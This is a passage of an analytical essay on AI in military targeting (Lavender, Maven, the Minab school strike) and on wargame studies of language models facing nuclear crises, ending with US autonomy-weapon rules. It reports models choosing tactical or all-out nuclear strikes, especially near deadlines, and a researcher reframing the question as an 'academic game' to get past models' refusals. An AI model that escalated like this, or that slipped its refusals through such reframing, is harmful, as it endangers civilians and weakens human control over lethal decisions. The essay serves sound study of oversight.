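If the alleged figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. This estimate is rough. If the sample was 300 people, for example, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Israel also did not attack everyone on the list. Gaza has more than two million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would be about one per 600 residents. In a test, that would look like an excellent false-engagement rate, as Patriot's one in 20,500 would have.

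Checking whether the target is a man would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The officers also described mistakes that this check would miss, in which a man had the same name as a militant or was using a phone that had once belonged to one. Israeli personnel in the strike-approval experiments tended to discount the software's information, but more scepticism would not have helped much, because an officer who distrusts a recommendation still needs time and evidence to find out what is wrong with it.

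Checking each of 37,000 people for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. Checking each for five minutes would take about 385 shifts, which 20 officers could complete in three weeks. Five minutes may still be too short for a decision to kill someone, but Israel could have multiplied the checking time by 15 with a modest number of trained staff. It would have had to accept fewer strikes in the meantime.

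Some of the urgency came from Hamas. Its fighters had killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, its rocket crews fired and moved on, and a commander could disappear into a tunnel. But the army had hours to strike a junior member asleep at home, and it could wait for him to come home another night. Officers also described superiors shouting at them to produce more targets after the air force had attacked the existing ones. In such cases, the time pressure on them came largely from the demand for targets, which Israel controlled.

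### How Maven finds a target

The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, covers more of the work between finding a target and attacking it. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage, and the software company Palantir built the present platform. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets in Iran and helping to choose the weapons.

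Suppose a satellite photographs several vehicles outside an Iranian warehouse. Maven can draw on more than 150 kinds of sensor, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, so it places the photograph on a map alongside radar tracks, intercepted signals and social media posts. Computer vision models, which recognise objects in images, label the vehicles as probable missile launchers. According to Defense One, the platform also compares its findings with other sources, including the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's records of foreign military sites.

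Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents about the warehouse. Maven can then add the launchers to a list of suggested targets, help officers rank them, and recommend an aircraft and a munition, taking fuel into account. An officer approves the strike on the same screen. The order goes to the unit that will carry it out, and afterwards Maven helps assess the damage. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that the platform reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

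Reports differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not create targets directly. The Times's description is more specific and fits Albergotti's account of a tool for reading documents.

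According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since, but these figures measure only how well they recognise objects by appearance. A model can correctly recognise a two-storey building without any information about who now uses it.

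### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, a pace that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The US total reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which means the pace fell to an average of just over 400 a day after the first day.

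The 86-second figure measures the pace of the bombing, not the time anyone had to think. Many officers worked at the same time, and they had chosen many of the targets long before. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, rather than deliberate targets, which planners select in advance. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of deliberate targets in Iran that the United States has compiled over decades. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

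The number of reviewers therefore limits how thorough the final check can be. The table assumes 1,000 targets, a 48-hour review period, and reviewers who each work 16 of those hours.

| Time spent on each target | Total work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 11 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 63 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 250 |

Even the last row is feasible for a military that employs thousands of intelligence analysts, though not all of them have the right training. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts. The software had produced more targets without a matching increase in the number of people who could check them.

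There were military reasons for a fast start. An attacker can surprise the enemy only once, and a missile launcher or air-defence radar that survives the first hours can be used to shoot back. These reasons apply to some targets much more than others. If 300 of the 1,000 could move or fire, a commander could attack those on the first day and spend another week checking the remaining 700. People and equipment might leave those sites in the meantime, which matters more for a barracks than for a runway. The United States and Israel also chose the date of the attack, so they could have finished checking the fixed targets before it began.

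### The school in Minab

US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, in the southern city of Minab, on the first morning of the strikes across Iran. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives 9.45 as the start of the strikes, and the provincial governor put the attack on the school at 10.45. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

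The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, that tool was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note.

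The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on entries typed by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Analysts reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry, and according to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office, the school was repeatedly "revalidated" as a legitimate target. Extra time alone would therefore not have saved the school. Reviewers had years, but each review that relied on the same old information repeated the mistake and made the entry look better supported.

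A change in war aims may have made matters worse. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy became a top priority for President Trump because it could interfere with shipping, whereas the DIA had historically focused on Iran's missiles and on other countries. If so, planners suddenly needed a part of the database analysts had neglected. A target list that is reliable on average can still be poor for the kind of target a new campaign focuses on.

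The Pentagon had also dismantled much of the organisation that might have checked for civilians. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and that current and former officials thought it would almost certainly have reduced harm. Some of those officials had worked on such policies, so they may have overestimated the effect, but a map of civilian activity would have shown a school.

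CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. If the team had to review all 1,000 first-day targets within 48 hours, ten people working 16 hours each would have nearly ten minutes per target, and one person less than a minute. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant may produce assessments faster, but it has less data to draw on if nobody keeps records of past mistakes.

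### Was the software to blame?

Albergotti's sources blame people, saying that analysts missed subtle changes in the images and overlooked public information or failed to add it to the database. The school appeared even in Iranian business listings. Software that compared old and new images or searched the internet might have caught the mistake. The military had computer vision tools for such comparisons, but reviewers normally used them only after noticing something odd, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to check.

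Later reporting weakens that defence of the reviewers. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports them as saying that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". If this is right, the software flagged the problem and the people in charge chose speed, which makes misplaced trust in the software a less likely explanation for the decision.

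The officials may have faced many alerts. In Syria in the 2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and if the Iranian list was similar, much of it would have carried a warning about age. If 400 of the 1,000 targets had such a warning, 25 reviewers spending an hour on each target would need two days to recheck them. A commander without 25 reviewers could still strike the other 600 first and postpone the flagged 400, so even a large number of alerts would not have forced anyone to ignore them.

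heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a middle position, in which the cause was old data combined with a greatly accelerated, software-supported process and too little human review. This fits most of the evidence. The false belief about the building was years older than the war and owed nothing to AI, while the pace reduced the chance that anyone would correct it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, also lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes. That could mean, for instance, that an approving officer assumed the platform would have stopped an outdated target from getting so far. The officer would then be relying on a check that somebody else had already dismissed.

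Another procedure, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether CENTCOM used it. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Because vetting is optional, it is the step a busy staff is most likely to skip when the pace rises.

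The official findings could resolve much of this, but the Pentagon has not published them. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. CENTCOM received an independent investigation in April, KEYT reports, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and several layers of possible missteps. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base. Until the Pentagon publishes the review, the accounts of ignored alerts and excessive trust rest on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to shift blame to another office.

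### Repeating a mistake at ten times the pace

A faster campaign can do more harm in a day at the same error rate. If 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake daily, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. Over the whole list, the number of mistakes would be the same at either pace, unless the force learns something during the campaign. At 100 strikes a day, it can investigate the first mistake before it has struck most of the list.

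Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in the first month. At that average pace, every week spent working out the cause meant about 3,000 more strikes, some of them probably based on equally old entries.

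CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

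Such checks could make a thorough review practical. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 buildings are wrongly listed, and that the software flags eight of those and 5 per cent of the valid ones. Reviewers would then have 58 cases to examine. At an hour each, four people could finish in two days, while the full list would take 63 people the same time. The software would miss two of the ten mistakes, probably at places that leave few traces online, such as a village clinic. An officer who treated the absence of a flag as proof that a listing was correct would be less likely than before to find them.

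Maven still cannot correct the master database, MIDB, by itself. Keeping people in charge of the official record is a sensible precaution against software that can generate false information, but it also means an error found in Maven can survive in MIDB and reappear in another plan. The most direct repair would not require AI. It would connect the analyst's tool to the database and require someone to answer each note.

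The Pentagon is nevertheless giving AI a larger role. It has announced an initiative in agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, and supporters of further automation hope it will close the gaps between systems. The effect will depend on which tasks the Pentagon assigns to agents and which it measures. An agent that looked for newer images whenever an entry was more than a year old could have prevented the Minab strike, but one that nominated more targets from the same entries would have made similar strikes more likely.

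Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports this warning. People had approved the site repeatedly, but their approval added little because none of them brought new evidence. Requiring a recent image and a named person to confirm a building's current use would make approval depend on new evidence, but it would also slow the campaign to the pace at which staff could complete these checks.

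### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One campaign is not enough to determine whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate. Airwars has tried to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, finds no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. The table's figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version. Deaths per strike are calculated from the other two rows.

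| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths reflect the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher pace therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance, because there were so few strikes in the earlier period.

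Other causes are at least as plausible as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and The Intercept concedes that this makes it nearly impossible to isolate AI's effect. The comparison does count against a confident claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large improvement should have shown up in the figures.

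A case from Syria shows how the software can work correctly and still contribute to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

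Maven correctly detected a vehicle. According to Barakat, the mistake was concluding that its occupants were a threat, which the commander had to judge quickly, with troops on the ground 300 metres away. Better detection gave the commander another decision to make without enough information to make it well. The situation imposed a deadline on the commander, but not on the planners who put the Minab building on a list.

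### Targets struck and war aims

The number of targets struck is an easily counted measure of efficiency, and it rises with faster software. During the war's second week, Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, praised AI for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and maintaining an effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

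Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems generate as many valuable military targets as possible but do not address whether hitting them will bring strategic success. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) found in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time aided by AI.

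Those failures do not show that Maven chose targets badly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and perhaps no list of targets could have made Iran's government give in. The United States also failed to win earlier wars in which it had overwhelming firepower but no such software. Nobody knows how the war would have gone at 100 strikes a day, but a tenfold increase in pace did not produce the result its advocates had expected.

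The number of targets struck can be misleading. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 fixed military buildings and 20 mobile missile launchers, and the commander wants to reopen a shipping lane. A force that destroys every building and ten launchers has struck 99 per cent of the targets, but tankers still cannot sail if the remaining ten launchers are enough to threaten them. Striking only the 20 launchers would produce a count about fifty times lower, but might do more to reopen the lane.

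Emptying the list also creates pressure to refill it. When the Israeli officers ran short of targets, their superiors demanded more, and lowering Lavender's threshold was one way to supply them. The additional names would have had lower scores, and so a greater chance of being wrong, but strikes on them would still count as equal successes in a tally of strikes.

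## Nuclear warning and simulated nuclear crises

A government warned of a nuclear attack has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land. The planners of the air campaign against Iran had more time, because they could have postponed a doubtful strike. A mistake would also be far worse than a single wrong airstrike, because retaliating against a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

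### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker outside Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty. The Soviet Union's Oko satellites, designed to detect the heat of missile engines, had reported an intercontinental missile launch from the United States. They then reported up to four more. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders needed much of that time to consider a warning and send out an order, so Petrov had only a few minutes.

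Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, and *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) also describes his job as alerting his superiors. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he did not report it to his superiors, while other accounts say he reported a false alarm. In both versions, an officer whose formal task was to pass on information in practice made a decision for the leadership. If the missiles had been real, his doubt would have left the leaders less time to respond.

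Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable but would have picked up the missiles some minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual. The online biography *Stanislav Petrov* adds that the message had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously quickly. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota.

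Petrov's superiors could also have waited for the radar check, and somebody above him would still have had to order a launch. Nobody knows whether passing on the warning would have led to war.

One good outcome is weak evidence about human judgement. If every duty officer had the same chance of rejecting such an alarm, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a chance as low as 5 per cent. Petrov thought his civilian training had helped him, so another officer might have acted differently. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. Less than four weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and claimed they had mistaken it for a military aircraft.

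The case does show that a person can contribute knowledge that a warning system lacks, such as how an attack would probably begin. An engineer could have written that knowledge into the software as a rule, but would have had to think of it first.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even without knowing about the satellites, Petrov would have had reason to doubt the alarm because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack every ten minutes, or about 52,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm in only one check in a million. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year and that the system never misses one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise about 53 false alarms and 10 true ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be real.

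A second, independent sensor greatly helps to distinguish real attacks from false alarms. In the following table, where all figures are invented, radar confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms.

| Chance of a real attack | Chance that an alarm is real | If radar confirms it | If radar shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 1% a year | 16% | 95% | 1% |
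| 1% a week, during a crisis | 91% | 99.9% | 33% |

If radar shows nothing after an alarm in a quiet year, the alarm is almost certainly false. In a crisis, the same alarm is much more likely to be real, and the chance of an attack is still one in three even when radar shows nothing. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when tension is high, as it was after the loss of the airliner.

The possible losses also differ from those in missile defence. An interceptor can save the base it protects, but retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. If a government waits, its main losses are some of its own missiles on the ground and perhaps its ability to give orders. In the expected-loss formula, the loss from a false engagement would be enormous, so a government should retaliate only when it is almost certain. A government with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait longer than one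 whose weapons are all in known silos.

### Language models as national leaders

Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but a government in a crisis also has to decide how far to escalate. Researchers have studied how language models make that choice by having them play national leaders or advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) found that models and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions in a US–China wargame. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had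 them simulate a discussion among the players.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Both sides acted at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

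The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The side that took the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A model's action resulted in all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. When a model crossed the tactical threshold, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

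The 95 per cent figure appears to cover every action ranked at 450 or above, including two, at 850 and 950, that threaten strikes on cities without carrying them out. It is the share of games, not of decisions, that included such an action. An average game contained about 31 decisions, so if models chose such an action one time in ten, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives a rate close to one in ten for the most aggressive model, at no more than 11 per cent of its actions.

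### How deadlines changed the models' play

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. On Payne's scale, a full-scale conventional assault ranks at 80 and a limited nuclear strike at 450.

| | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with deadline | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins against other models, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
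| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games (17 per cent) and in all eight with a deadline, counting a game against itself as two, one for each side. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about three times in a thousand, so something about the deadline games made a difference.

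In one of them, the two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It called nuclear use extremely dangerous, but it saw the alternative as "certain strategic defeat", so it made a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude then lost to a sudden escalation. A military tester who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games could have made the same mistake.

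The deadlines in the tournament limited the number of turns but not the time the models had to think about each one. The results therefore show what a model may do when it is losing and has one move left, but not what happens when it has to answer in five seconds instead of fifty. A person in Petrov's position faces both kinds of pressure at once.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so the effects of deadline and scenario cannot be fully separated. Two of the four deadline scenarios came close to encouraging nuclear use. In one, the models read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in the other that "all options must be considered". But the text of the mineral contest does not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in both of its games there. Payne also mentions early rounds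 of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds would allow a comparison within the same scenario, but the tournament's list of open-ended games does not include any such rounds.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) is a cleaner test, in which two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each copy's payoff was highest if it attacked while the other did nothing, but both received more if neither attacked than if both did. When the game's length was uncertain, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in war. When Chupilkin told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

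Game theory predicts this result. In the tenth and final round, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so it gains by attacking. Each player can foresee this, which removes the reason for restraint in the ninth round, and the same reasoning works back to the first. The models responded sensibly to the payoffs they were given. A real crisis may not have such payoffs or a last round, because governments have to live with the consequences after a deadline passes.

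### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's scoring also favoured aggression. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. If only one state launched all-out nuclear war, it could win outright, since the rules declared mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. But a model that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, so the models' refusal to concede may largely have been good play.

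The LessWrong critique concentrates on accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally rising one to three steps on the scale, and none ever fell. Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a campaign of tactical strikes and a final warning, into all-out war. Payne discloses this but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go to all-out war, which its choices do not support.

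The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was accidental, but none ever did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This finding bears on real false alarms, because telling the other side that an escalation was unintended might be the quickest way to prevent a war in a real crisis.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models, not about people. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict what human leaders will do, but a military considering delegating decisions to a model needs data about models. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learned from a skewed sample, since published work on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use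 nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the training data.

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use high by historical standards, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders knew their decisions could kill people, so a fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same rules. Nobody appears to have published one.

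*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four simulations that ranged from a crisis over Taiwan to a wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. Both models and students tended to choose more severe actions as the crises went on. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

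### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in wording can alter the results dramatically. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected to win.

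With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was about to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was comfortably ahead, but in none when the prompt was in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An instruction with so little apparent bearing on the decision more than doubled the launch rate, so one percentage from one game is a poor estimate of what a model would do elsewhere. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which is about sovereignty over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

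*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, without a score. The models recommended one of several listed actions in each of 151 scenarios, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Adding two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of threats and use by only 4 percentage points. Alarming language alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the model's sharp change in behaviour in Payne's games. The combination of a deadline and a score that penalised restraint is a more likely cause.

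Even a 2 per cent rate would be high in a long crisis, since 31 independent decisions would have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one such recommendation. The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice that changed so often would be hard to rely on. However, consistency does not guarantee restraint, as Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

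Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. The effect of knowing when the game will end is more likely to last, because it follows from the incentives. A government would be most tempted to delegate when time is about to run out, and a model's earlier restraint is then least useful for predicting what it will do.

### Commitments to human control

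No nuclear-armed state has publicly proposed letting a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The statement is a political commitment and provides no means of verification.

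In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count in August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, had said in some form that people will stay in control of such decisions.

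These commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons and its execution, not the assessment of warnings, which was Petrov's job. A government could replace the officer in the bunker with software that passes every alarm straight to the president, and a person would still make the final decision. The president would have a few more minutes, but nobody would have questioned the warning first. Using software to draft the president's options would also be consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi, even if the software listed a nuclear threat on one run and omitted it on the next.

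## Testing and approval before authority is transferred

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but they must still decide when a machine may fire conventional weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets out what developers must show before an autonomous weapon enters service and which officials must approve it.

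The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, first issued the directive in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

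### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The hypothetical air-defence battery meets this definition if it fires unless the commander stops it. If the commander has to approve each launch, the battery is semi-autonomous, because it attacks only targets that a person has selected.

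A person may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or selecting targets themselves.

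Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which a 2018 US government paper described as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. As the Congressional Research Service explains, people can exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling each shot. The battery's commander might exercise that judgment by switching the battery to automatic for six hours.

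This flexibility suits air defence, where a crew may have only 27 seconds, but two reviewers could disagree about the same battery and the text would not settle it. The requirements for controls are more definite. The display must show operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The Patriot officer who readied the launchers in 2003 needed that information, because the officer did not know the batteries were in automatic mode. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further instructions.

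### The senior reviews and who escapes them

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, the officials examine the design and the test plans, including how the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that operators can use it with proper judgment. Lawyers must have reviewed it, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. If its algorithms, missions, targets or likely opponents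 later change enough to take it outside the original approval, the officials must review it again.

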